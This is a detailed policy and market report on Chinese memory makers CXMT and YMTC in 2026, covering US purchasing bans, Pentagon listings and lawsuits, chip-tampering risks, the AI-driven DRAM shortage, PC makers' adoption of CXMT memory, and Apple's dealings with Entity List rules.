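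The law firm Wiley warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that some products would need new designs. The Council estimates that modifying a product would cost its manufacturer $150,000 to $500,000, with an average of $325,000. If CXMT memory saved $10 per laptop (an invented figure), a manufacturer would need to sell 32,500 consumer laptops to cover the average cost of a separate design. A large manufacturer could do that easily, while a small one might prefer to drop CXMT from everything it sells. A memory shortage makes separate lines more attractive, because CXMT memory saves more money and may be the only memory available. Large PC makers also already have separate business and consumer lines, so the ban seems more likely to keep CXMT out of business laptops than out of every model.

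### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon's list has a different legal basis, Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal 2021. The Secretary of Defense must publish a new list every year. A later amendment widened the grounds for listing and required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company.

CXMT first appeared on the Pentagon's list in January 2025. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted an update that left out both CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it within hours without a public explanation, according to DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm. On the same day, the FAR Council filed its proposed purchasing rule, written with the Pentagon's help, which names both companies and would ban government purchases of their chips.

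The next list came out on 8 June 2026. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, count 65 additions and 10 removals. Its 188 entities include CXMT, YMTC and SMIC, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026).

A listing mainly limits a company's dealings with the government. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, explains that the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with a listed company or one it controls. The Department of Homeland Security may not use federal funds to give a listed company contracts, grants or loans, and the Department of Energy may not support it financially. From 2027, contractors also may not supply the Pentagon with certain products that include listed companies' goods, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section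 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best-Value Awards* (2026). A company can also face problems if its lobbying firm represents a listed one.

| | Section 5949 | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Why it covers CXMT and YMTC | Congress named them in the statute | The Pentagon designated them and can remove them |
| Buyers affected | All federal executive agencies | Mainly the Pentagon |
| What they may not buy | Products and services that include the companies' chips | Anything directly from the companies, and from 2027 certain products that include their goods |
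| Starting date | 23 December 2027 | 30 June 2026 for direct purchases |
| Private company buying CXMT memory for consumer laptops | Allowed | Allowed |

A listing can still do commercial damage. YMTC says it has lost business with American partners, according to Scarcella's Reuters report on its lawsuit against the Pentagon. CXMT seems to have attracted investors without trouble, at least in China. In August 2026 it passed the technology group Tencent to become the country's most valuable listed company, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*.

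### CXMT's lawsuit

CXMT sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington on 28 August 2026. The company says it has no affiliation with the Chinese military and spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information to challenge the listing, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon never properly explained why it removed the company from the list in February and put it back in June.

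CXMT also argues that its chips follow JEDEC's civilian standards, as its rivals' memory does. This is a good answer to the claim that they are "military grade", which was the Pentagon's original ground for the listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. Parts for weapons often have to withstand extreme temperatures, shock or radiation, and a chip that can't withstand them can still meet the DDR5 standard.

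But the Pentagon based the June listing on CXMT's ties to the Chinese government. It described the company as "directly affiliated" with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and indirectly affiliated with the commission that holds the state's shares in companies. A manufacturer of purely civilian memory could have both ties. Mark Shi, a Shanghai compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), said the case would test whether such broad ties are enough to justify a listing.

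Meeting a civilian standard doesn't rule out military use either, since an army's office computers use the same DDR5 as anyone else's. In YMTC's parallel lawsuit, the Pentagon told the court in May 2026 that it had "substantial" evidence for the listing because YMTC's products have military applications (Law360, *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2026). That test seems too broad to be useful, because Samsung's and Micron's memory has military applications too.

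CXMT sued at a good time, after three rulings against the Pentagon in the same month. On 7 August a judge temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). One mistake was confusing the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. A fund could put a tenth of its money into a large company and still own only a tiny part of it. In November, Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had since removed WuXi from the list under a court order.

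On 14 August an appeals court partly reversed a decision against the drone maker DJI. It held that a lower court could not uphold a listing for reasons the Pentagon had not given, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026). Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Garcia wrote that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified material against it, and let it respond, before making the listing final. The Pentagon had argued that advance notice might let companies hide their ties to the Chinese government. Garcia found this implausible for Hesai, which was already on the list and knew the Pentagon was interested in it.

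The Hesai decision may help CXMT. Garcia relied on earlier cases about terrorist organisations, which held that a chance to submit evidence is not enough if the organisation can't answer the government's own material. CXMT's year of correspondence would therefore not satisfy the requirement if the Pentagon withheld its unclassified material until June. But the court left Hesai on the list and sent the case back so that the Pentagon could follow the proper procedure. The Pentagon may list the company again, so CXMT could win on the same point and gain little except time.

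The court appears not to have ruled in CXMT's case by early December 2026. Even if CXMT won completely, the purchasing ban would remain, because Section 5949 names CXMT and does not depend on the Pentagon's list.

### What a tampered memory chip could do

The FAR Council's main reason for the purchasing ban is that a hostile manufacturer could hide a back door or malicious firmware in a chip. Buyers would struggle to find either once the chip was inside a product.

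YMTC sued Micron and a firm called DCI over claims that YMTC's chips could spy on Americans, arguing that memory can't be used for spying in this way. Memory chips have no radio, network connection or processor with which to select data and send it out, as TweakTown explains in its account of the complaint. YMTC has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is mostly right about a bare memory chip on its own.

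A chip could still do harm without sending anything. DRAM holds passwords, encryption keys and running programs, usually unencrypted. In principle, a manufacturer could add a small circuit that detects a rare sequence of data and then changes particular bits. An attacker who got that sequence onto the computer, perhaps through a web page, could use the changed bits to take control and then spy with ordinary malicious software. In 2015, researchers at Google used changed bits to give an ordinary program full control of a computer. They exploited Rowhammer, an accidental weakness in many DRAM chips, by repeatedly reading the same rows of cells until bits flipped in neighbouring rows.

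A manufacturer could also design a chip to fail on a certain date or after receiving a signal. Investigators might have trouble telling such a failure from a defect.

The security risk from flash memory depends on whether the buyer gets bare NAND chips or a finished drive. A finished drive includes a controller, a small processor that runs its own firmware and handles every file. Malicious firmware could replace part of the operating system as the computer starts. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group, which many researchers link to the US National Security Agency, had rewritten the firmware of hard drives from several major brands. The group appears to have done this after the drives left the factory. The case is good evidence that storage firmware can be used for spying, but not that any manufacturer has deliberately made its drives capable of it.

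Tampering with memory chips at the factory would be a clumsy way to attack a particular target. A maker of commodity memory rarely knows which computer a chip will end up in, so it might have to alter a large batch to reach a single ministry. That makes it more likely that a customer or laboratory will find the extra circuit, which could end the company's foreign sales. Some processors also encrypt the contents of memory, so changing a few bits on the chip usually produces nonsense instead of a chosen result. This protection is more common in servers than in consumer laptops.

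There is little public evidence of tampering. The Council names no altered chip from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC. Its most concrete evidence is a count of eight major ransomware attacks on the semiconductor industry in 2022, though these were attacks on companies, not cases of tampered chips. The government may have secret evidence, but what it has made public shows only that tampering is possible. That may be enough to justify a ban for weapons and intelligence systems, because the damage could be severe and other suppliers exist. It is a weaker argument for banning the same chips from a payroll office, and weaker still for banning them from a family's laptop.

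The exemption for existing equipment is also hard to reconcile with the fear of tampering. An altered chip from 2026 would be just as dangerous in 2028, yet agencies may keep it and even install spare parts covered by the ban alongside it. The exemption makes sense as a way to limit costs, but it leaves some of the supposed danger in place for years.

### How a supply cut-off differs

The Council's other security argument is about supply disruption, and a purchasing ban is much less useful against that. Tampering does damage through installed chips, so an agency that avoids a suspect manufacturer reduces the danger to its own computers whatever other buyers do. In a cut-off, which would require no tampering or secrecy from China, installed chips keep working and the harm comes from the chips that do not arrive.

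The damage would depend on how much of the world's supply disappeared and how quickly other manufacturers could replace it. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue is only about 9%, but Samsung and Micron have little to spare in a shortage. If CXMT stopped exporting, its foreign customers would have to compete for the remaining supply, and prices would rise even for agencies that had never bought Chinese chips.

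The purchasing ban could reduce this exposure if it led manufacturers to drop Chinese memory from products for all their customers, as supporters of a general ban also want. But manufacturers would then have to replace CXMT's chips during the present shortage, and would themselves cause a smaller version of the same supply loss.

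## PC makers and CXMT memory in the 2026 shortage

By August 2026 HP, Asus and Acer were putting small amounts of CXMT's DRAM into laptops sold outside the United States. The memory was reportedly no cheaper than Samsung's, but the companies wanted it because they were afraid of running short. They kept their orders small partly to avoid offending their other suppliers, which were not selling them enough memory.

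### How AI demand used up ordinary memory

The shortage began with HBM. ChinaTalk estimates that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now devote about 40% of their DRAM capacity to it. Micron has told investors that HBM3E, a recent generation, needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. Each bit of HBM3E gained by switching production therefore means about three fewer bits of ordinary DDR5 memory.

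But HBM is only part of the explanation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled while revenue from ordinary DDR memory rose 500%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网. Counterpoint attributes much of this to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents run ordinary software as well as AI models, so cloud companies need more CPUs, and each CPU needs DRAM. Cloud AI systems used to have four GPUs for every CPU. They now have about two, and Counterpoint expects the ratio to approach one to one.

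If HBM were the only cause, the shortage might have eased by now. A factory can switch from HBM back to ordinary DRAM by changing the masks that carry the circuit pattern, although its stacking equipment would then sit idle. Some ordinary DRAM already earns better margins than HBM3E, according to ChinaTalk, which gives factories a reason to switch. But this does little for laptop makers if cloud companies buy the extra DDR5 for their servers.

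Data centres, whose owners can outbid almost anyone, will take between 50% and 70% of all the memory chips made in 2026, according to estimates that CSIS cites. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that memory would make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year and 68% next year, while their total spending rose by half. If so, the companies would spend about 9% less on everything else in 2027, including processors and buildings, which is hard to believe. By late November TrendForce had lowered its forecast for 2027 memory revenue because some cloud companies had begun cutting their orders, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). It still expected DRAM to stay in short supply because other cloud companies would quickly take what the first ones gave up.

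North American cloud companies also finished negotiating multi-year supply agreements before placing their extra server orders in the third quarter, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases. These ceilings protect the buyers who have them and leave everyone else competing for the remaining supply.

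Memory makers can't increase supply quickly. The research firm IDC projected that DRAM output would grow 16% in 2026, as The Wire China reported in May. To grow much faster, a company has to build a factory, fit it with clean rooms, install the machines and then spend months raising the yield. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start production only in 2028. Memory makers are also wary of overbuilding, because earlier booms ended in gluts and a $20 billion factory could end up half empty.

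### Prices up to December 2026

DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Revenue was 4.7 times that of a year earlier, but the number of bits shipped had grown by only about 4%. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price rose to about 4.5 times what it was. At the new average, 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) of laptop memory would cost $243, up from about $54. A laptop maker's actual bill would differ because the average includes HBM and server parts.

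Other published figures vary widely. Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) put the rise at threefold over 18 months, while TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* reported that spot prices had risen by 400% or more in a year. Spot prices are for immediate delivery. Large manufacturers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate in advance and which tend to fluctuate less.

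Prices are still rising, but more slowly. In November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, then 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the third and fourth (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Compounded, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. TrendForce expects NAND to return to oversupply and fall in price, so the shortage may stop helping YMTC well before it stops helping CXMT.

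PC makers may still not get all the memory they want, even though prices are rising more slowly. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This probably describes what is left for buyers without long-term agreements rather than total output, which TrendForce expects to keep growing. According to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, PC makers have supply agreements for 2026, but the supply of PC memory may fall in 2027 as factories switch to server products. PC makers therefore keep buying even though expensive memory is hurting their sales, and their buying adds to the shortage.

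CSIS notes that Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15% to 20% going into 2026. IDC forecasts that the PC market will shrink by more than 11% this year.

### From testing to small orders

On 5 February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that four PC makers were considering Chinese memory for the first time. Mishra (2026) gave the details for Reuters in *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus mull using Chinese memory chips*. HP had begun testing CXMT's DRAM and planned to watch the market until about the middle of the year. If supplies were still tight and prices still rising, it would probably start buying for products sold outside the United States. Dell was also testing CXMT's parts because it feared prices would rise all year.

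Acer was open to using Chinese memory if its Chinese contract manufacturers bought it, and Asus asked its production partners in China to help find some. Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips, report claims* points out that PC brands normally buy important components themselves and leave only the less critical ones to contractors.

HP's conditions were met by the summer. Nikkei Asia reported in early August that several PC makers had finished testing CXMT's memory around mid-year and that HP, Asus and Acer had begun using it. Wang (2026) reports in *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* that the companies are using limited quantities in selected budget notebooks, all for sale outside the United States.

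| Company | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HP | Testing CXMT's DRAM | Small amounts in some non-US notebooks |
| Dell | Testing CXMT's DRAM | Not among the users Nikkei named |
| Acer | Willing, if Chinese contractors bought it | Small amounts in some non-US notebooks |
| Asus | Asking Chinese partners to find some | Small amounts in some non-US notebooks |

Dell's position is uncertain. In June, *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron for homegrown CXMT and YMTC* (Liu, 2026) had already named Dell, HP and Corsair as companies adopting the chips. Corsair is an American brand that sells memory modules to people who build or upgrade their own PCs. Module brands buy chips, solder them onto small circuit boards and sell the modules under their own names. They had good reason to move early, since by September the large memory makers were sending them notices about supply,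 according to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026).

Motherboard makers have also helped. In July, Gigabyte announced support for CXMT memory running at 8,200 million transfers per second. In *Gigabyte announces support for Chinese-made CXMT memory*, however, Killian (2026) doubted whether customers could find any to buy.

It is unclear how far ahead CXMT has sold its output. *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) reported in July that brands had rushed to place orders and that bookings extended to the end of 2027. PC supply chain sources attributed the rush to easing tension between Washington and Beijing and to news that Apple was lobbying for permission to use the chips. But Nikkei's sources said in August that buyers could not book CXMT's DRAM beyond the current quarter. Both accounts may be true if CXMT had promised most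 of its future output to favoured customers and was selling the rest one quarter at a time. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reported that CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, announced long-term supply agreements with several major customers in November, which gives this explanation some support. HP, Asus and Acer do not appear to have announced any larger purchases by early December.

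### Qualification

A chip that meets the JEDEC standard should work in any computer designed for that standard, but a manufacturer that sells millions of laptops won't rely on the standard alone. Qualifying a new DRAM supplier takes months and, according to TechRadar, involves signal-integrity testing, thermal work and validation of the whole platform.

Signal integrity means that the memory chip and the processor can read each other's electrical pulses at full speed. At the 5.6 gigabits per second of ordinary laptop DDR5, a bit lasts about 0.18 billionths of a second, and a small reflection from a badly matched connection can blur it into the next one. Signal integrity depends on the circuit board as well as the chip, so engineers have to test the two together.

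A DRAM cell loses its charge faster when it is warm, so a chip that works on a laboratory bench may lose bits inside a thin laptop beside a hot processor. Platform validation then covers the combinations that customers will use, such as different processors, firmware versions and module sizes, and routine events such as waking from sleep. Memory faults are hard to trace because they show up as random crashes or damaged files, which a customer will blame on the laptop.

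The PC makers haven't published what this costs. A hypothetical $1 million of engineering time would add $10 to the cost of each laptop if spread over 100,000 laptops, or 20 cents if spread over 5 million. Small trial orders are therefore a poor way to recover the expense, and a company that places only small orders must expect some other benefit.

The cost of testing also explains why PC makers tend to keep a supplier they have qualified. HP had to weigh that cost before it placed its first order with CXMT. For the next order, HP has already paid for the tests, so it can just compare prices and delivery dates. A new rival would have to offer HP enough to cover the cost of another round of tests.

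Having qualified a supplier's memory gives a PC maker only a limited reason to keep buying it. Each qualification covers one chip in one design, and engineers must repeat much of the work when the supplier moves to a new manufacturing process or the PC maker moves to a new processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are already qualified nearly everywhere, so a buyer can easily return to them. CXMT is therefore easier to drop than a microcontroller supplier, whose customers have written software for its chip.

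ChinaTalk says the most defensible argument against letting American companies buy from CXMT is that customers tend to stay with a supplier. But it expects customers to prefer the three big suppliers again by 2028 because their memory is better. This seems right for expensive laptops. Buyers of budget laptops rarely notice the difference, so CXMT could keep that business by being slightly cheaper once the shortage ends. Carmakers would be slower to switch in either direction. CSIS notes that the time they need to qualify parts has locked them into their existing Western suppliers.

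### The value of a second source

A second supplier can lower the price a buyer pays the first, even if the buyer never orders from the second. Suppose a laptop sells for $800 and everything in it except the memory costs $500. The manufacturer still makes money if it pays $290 for memory, so a sole supplier that knows this can charge close to $300. If the manufacturer has also qualified a second supplier that asks $240, the first can't charge much more than $240, which saves the manufacturer up to $60 a laptop.

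A PC maker can bargain by threatening to switch memory suppliers only if the second supplier has chips to sell. If that supplier can provide memory for one laptop in twenty, the PC maker can threaten to move only a twentieth of its order. The first supplier must also care about losing the sale, and in 2026 Samsung could sell the same capacity to a cloud company.

ChinaTalk argues that qualifying CXMT would still give buyers enough leverage to reduce the big suppliers' margins and, ideally, bring back fixed-price agreements. Suppliers had begun replacing these with contracts that let them adjust the price after delivery, which leaves a laptop maker unsure what the chips already in its products will cost. Large cloud companies have since obtained price ceilings by committing to enormous purchases over several years, and Chinese competition probably had little to do with it.

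Reports from PC makers suggest that memory suppliers currently have the leverage. Jeongku Choi, an analyst at Counterpoint, says customers now compete to secure supply and no longer focus on negotiating prices. A supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus told Nikkei that they did not want to neglect a potentially important source in such a tight market. That is a reason to line up CXMT as a backup supplier. CXMT may give PC makers bargaining power later, when the big three have chips to spare and a laptop maker can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

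### Whether buyers come for low prices

Low prices don't explain why Western companies want Chinese DRAM in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory* quotes one of Nikkei's sources as saying that CXMT's memory was "definitely no cheaper than the likes of Samsung". Goodrich told The Wire China that a subsidised national champion able to sell below market rates was bound to be attractive, which is a reasonable description of what happened in solar panels but not of the 2026 DRAM market.

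A single anonymous buyer could be mistaken or unlucky, but CXMT's accounts support the same conclusion. Its gross margin in the third quarter was 89.53%, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), which means production costs took about 10.50 yuan of every 100 yuan in sales. A company selling chips below cost could not earn that margin. The margin shows that CXMT, like its rivals, is profiting from the shortage, but it does not prove that CXMT charges as much as Samsung, since subsidies may have lowered its costs and most of its sales are in China.

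CXMT's high gross margin also means it could cut its prices sharply later. If it halved them and its costs stayed the same, its gross margin would still be about 79%. Goodrich's worry may therefore be premature rather than wrong. In a glut, prices could fall far enough to hurt every manufacturer, and a state-backed one might tolerate losses for longer than the others.

For now, a laptop maker would design a separate model around CXMT's memory because it may not get enough from other suppliers. A company short of 100,000 memory kits loses the profit on 100,000 laptops, and avoiding that loss can easily justify paying the full market price for Chinese kits.

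### The estimate that open access would slow price rises

ChinaTalk estimates that letting American customers buy freely from CXMT could make the coming price increases 5% to 15% smaller. Under TrendForce's forecast, laptop memory that costs $243 at the end of 2026 would cost $20 to $75 more a year later. Reducing that increase by 5% to 15% would save about $1 to $11 per laptop.

The essay does not derive the range from a model of the market and describes it as rough. Its starting point is a calculation of how many wafers each manufacturer can process in a month, using the middle of the range where estimates differ:

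| Manufacturer | Wafers a month | Share used for HBM | Left for ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together | 1,595,000 | 40% | 957,000 |
| CXMT | 300,000 | 20% | 240,000 |

The essay calculates that unrestricted access to CXMT could increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by a quarter, since 240,000 is about 25% of 957,000. It calls this estimate naive, and it is, because CXMT's wafers are already part of world supply. If HP buys memory that would have gone to the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, Xiaomi has to buy the same amount elsewhere, perhaps from Samsung, and the world has no more memory than before. Prices might fall for American buyers and rise for Chinese ones.

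Counting wafers also overstates CXMT's share of memory output, because its older process puts fewer bits on each wafer. On these estimates, it has about 16% of the four companies' wafers but only 9% of DRAM revenue. Some of that gap comes from its lack of HBM sales, and some from the smaller amount of memory on each wafer.

The estimate also assumes that CXMT would compete on price. ChinaTalk concedes that the savings would shrink if CXMT raised its prices to match its rivals', and Nikkei's sources suggest that it has. The lower end of the range therefore looks more plausible than the upper end, at least until new factories open. CXMT reportedly aims to double its capacity to 600,000 wafers a month, according to PC Gamer's *Chinese RAM is reportedly landing in laptops from HP, Asus and Acer*. That would increase the world's memory supply and lower prices, regardless of who was allowed to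 buy from CXMT. Foreign orders would affect prices mainly if they led CXMT to add more capacity than it would for China alone.

### What keeps the volumes small

CXMT puts Chinese customers first. Its factories were already full with orders from companies such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba Cloud, some of them under long-term contracts, and it reportedly also gives priority to Huawei. Only 3% of its 2025 revenue came from outside mainland China and Hong Kong. That share may understate foreign brands' use of its chips, because a sale to a Chinese contractor that assembles laptops for Acer or Asus could count as a Chinese sale.

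Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron decide which customers go without memory in a shortage, and that power is enough to limit PC makers' orders from CXMT. An executive at a PC company told Nikkei, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment." There is no public evidence that any of the three has threatened a customer, but a laptop maker that depends on Samsung for most of its memory would risk that supply for a small amount from CXMT.

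Performance matters less in the products that now use CXMT's chips. The higher power use of an older process is a serious drawback in expensive thin laptops but tolerable in budget models. Gigabyte's tests suggest that raw speed isn't the obstacle. CXMT announced mass production on a newer DRAM platform in September, according to TechSpot's *China's CXMT just entered mass production of memory chips* (2026), so the gap with newer processes may be narrowing.

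Political risk affects how far ahead companies will plan. Lee's sources said Washington had briefly planned to put CXMT on the Entity List without announcing it. A listing could cut CXMT off from more of the tools and spare parts it needs to keep delivering. Marcus Chen of the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide told The Wire China that the threat of new export controls could discourage American companies from making long-term deals. He added that many customers would currently take anything they could get.

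Of these limits, CXMT's shortage of spare chips and buyers' fear of the big three seem to restrict the number of laptops with CXMT memory the most. Both would remain even if the US government said it had no objection to the trade. Politics better explains where the laptops are sold.

### Separate products for separate markets

HP planned from the start to use CXMT's memory only outside the United States. If no American model contains the chips, HP has less to trace and certify under the federal purchasing ban, and less to explain to members of Congress who want tougher restrictions. It also avoids the risk that a new tariff or import ban will hold up finished laptops at the border.

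Separating products by market keeps most of these laptops out of American offices, which addresses much of the concern about tampering. It does very little to limit CXMT's revenue, because the company earns the same from a chip wherever the finished laptop is sold. CXMT also learns as much from a customer's complaints.

American buyers benefit from Chinese memory, and depend on it, even if manufacturers use it only in laptops sold elsewhere. Suppose a manufacturer sells 4 million laptops in the United States and 6 million elsewhere, but can get memory for only 9 million from the three big suppliers. If it puts CXMT memory in 1 million of its foreign laptops, it can build all 10 million and still use Korean or American memory in every laptop for the United States. If China then stopped the exports, the manufacturer would be 1 million laptops short. It could protect its American customers only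 by taking the whole loss in other countries, and it would more likely spread the shortage across its markets or raise prices everywhere.

The boundary is also easier to keep for laptops than for memory modules. A laptop maker can reserve a model number for Europe or Asia, although some of those laptops will still reach the United States through travellers and second-hand dealers. A module brand sells a standard part that fits almost any recent PC, and it may use chips from several manufacturers under the same product name. Someone in the United States who upgrades a computer with a well-known American brand of memory could get CXMT chips that neither the customer nor HP or Dell chose.

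## Apple and Chinese memory in 2022 and 2026

HP, Asus and Acer apparently began buying CXMT's memory without first asking the US government. Apple did ask, although American law does not stop private companies from buying the chips. It had faced a similar dispute in 2022, when it considered using YMTC's flash memory in iPhones but dropped the plan about two months before the government put YMTC on the Entity List. That listing restricts what Apple may send to YMTC, including design information, but does not restrict purchases from the company. CXMT is not on the list, and in 2026 Apple wanted an assurance that CXMT would not be added.

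### YMTC's flash memory in 2022

In early September 2022 Apple told the Financial Times that it was evaluating YMTC's NAND for some iPhones sold in China but was not considering it for phones sold elsewhere. Later that month Marco Rubio and three other senators from both parties expressed "extreme concern" in a letter. They argued that a partnership with YMTC would reward unfair Chinese trade practices "no matter the intended market", The Wire China reported. Chuck Schumer led an effort to stop the deal and have YMTC added to the Entity List, according to MacRumors (2026).

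| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early September | Apple confirms that it is evaluating YMTC's NAND |
| Late September | Four senators object |
| 7 October | The Commerce Department publishes its new chip controls and puts YMTC on its Unverified List |
| 17 October | Nikkei Asia reports that Apple has frozen the plan |
| Mid-December | The Commerce Department adds YMTC to the Entity List |
| 23 December | President Biden signs the defence act that contains the federal purchasing ban |

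The Unverified List names companies for which American officials could not complete an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods went where the buyer said they would. It is milder than the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had just announced that it could move a company to the Entity List if a foreign government blocked its checks for 60 days.

Apple had already stopped its plan before YMTC was added to the Entity List, so the listing can't have ended it. The prospect of a listing may have, along with the senators' letter. Apple also had a commercial reason to hesitate, because American toolmakers pulled their staff out of YMTC's factory after the October controls, and Apple could not be sure that YMTC could deliver for years ahead.

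Giving up the plan cost Apple little. YMTC's chips were reportedly at least a fifth cheaper than its rivals', but NAND prices were falling across the market in late 2022 and Apple's existing suppliers had plenty to sell.

The senators' influence on the listing itself is harder to judge. The Commerce Department said it listed YMTC because goods shipped to the company risked ending up with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company already under heavy American restrictions. Officials had reportedly been looking into YMTC's dealings with Huawei since the spring, so they might have listed it even if Apple had never shown interest.

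### What the Entity List requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started the Entity List in 1997 to keep American goods out of foreign weapons programmes. It later widened the grounds for listing to cover any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy, as its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explain. The government can list a company that has broken no export rule if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company takes part in such activity or poses a significant risk of doing so.

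A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides on changes to the list. Any of the four departments can propose a change. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

The legal basis is section 744.11 of the export regulations, which BIS publishes under the title *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*. Each company's entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. Some entries cover only particular items, but YMTC's covers everything subject to the export regulations. An American wholesaler therefore needs a licence to ship YMTC a box of screwdrivers, though it could ship the same box to most Chinese factories without one.

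The license requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments of American items between two foreign countries, and transfers within one country. Companies usually can't use the standing exceptions that let other exports go without a license. BIS most commonly reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse unless the applicant gives a good reason not to.

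The export rules cover software and technology as well as goods. They define "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use something, so emailing an unpublished circuit drawing to YMTC is an export. BIS says that releasing controlled technology to a listed company's employee inside the United States may also need a licence, as a "deemed export". Selling that employee a physical product in the United States is not prohibited unless the seller knows that the employee intends to take it out of the country without permission.

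### Why buying a chip is a different act

BIS says that being on the list "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that entity". BIS also has no jurisdiction over imports into the United States.

The licence requirement applies only when the listed company is the purchaser, the end-user, the final recipient or an intermediary such as a freight agent. When Apple buys flash memory from YMTC, YMTC is the seller and receives money, while Apple or its contract manufacturer receives the goods. BIS does not prohibit bank transfers to listed companies as such, although a bank may not knowingly finance an illegal export.

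The same item can need a licence in one direction only. BIS (2020) told importers that they could still bring Huawei phones into the United States after the company's listing, but that they needed a licence to send one back to Huawei, even for a repair.

BIS treats any dealing with a listed company as a warning sign, and it tells buyers to make sure that American items they buy from such a company reached it lawfully. YMTC makes its flash chips in Wuhan, so this advice has little bearing on a bare chip, but it could matter for a finished drive that contains an American controller.

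Americans generally may not do any business with companies on the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, including buying from them. People who call a company "blacklisted" often don't say which list they mean, but the main legal question for Apple's purchase is which list the supplier is on.

### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

A listed company's restrictions also apply to its branches and operating divisions, but normally not to a separately incorporated subsidiary unless it acts as a front for the parent. An exporter could therefore ship to an unlisted subsidiary of YMTC after checking that the goods would stay there.

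On 29 September 2025 BIS closed this gap with what exporters call the Affiliates Rule. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which one or more listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. For example, if YMTC owned 30% of a company that assembles drives and another company on the Entity List owned 25%, their combined stake would be 55%, and an exporter would need a licence to supply the assembler even though it is on no list itself.

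The rule was in force for six weeks. The Trump administration agreed to suspend it in the trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025 (International Trade Insights, 2025), and the suspension began on 10 November. The suspension was due to end a year later, but four days before that date BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the continuing trade truce.

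The Affiliates Rule is therefore not in force in early December 2026, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. Its return would make little direct difference to Apple's plans, because the rule restricts exports to affiliates, not purchases from them. It would not cover CXMT unless listed companies together owned at least half of it, and there is no public sign that they do. The rule would matter more if the government later listed CXMT, because any factory CXMT ran through a majority-owned subsidiary would then fall under the same restrictions without BIS having to name it.

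### Apple's request for an assurance

Chinese media reported in February 2026 that Apple was considering both CXMT and YMTC as suppliers. Apple first approached the Commerce Department around late May, seeking a guarantee that the department would not add CXMT to the Entity List. *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a Financial Times report based on six people familiar with the talks.

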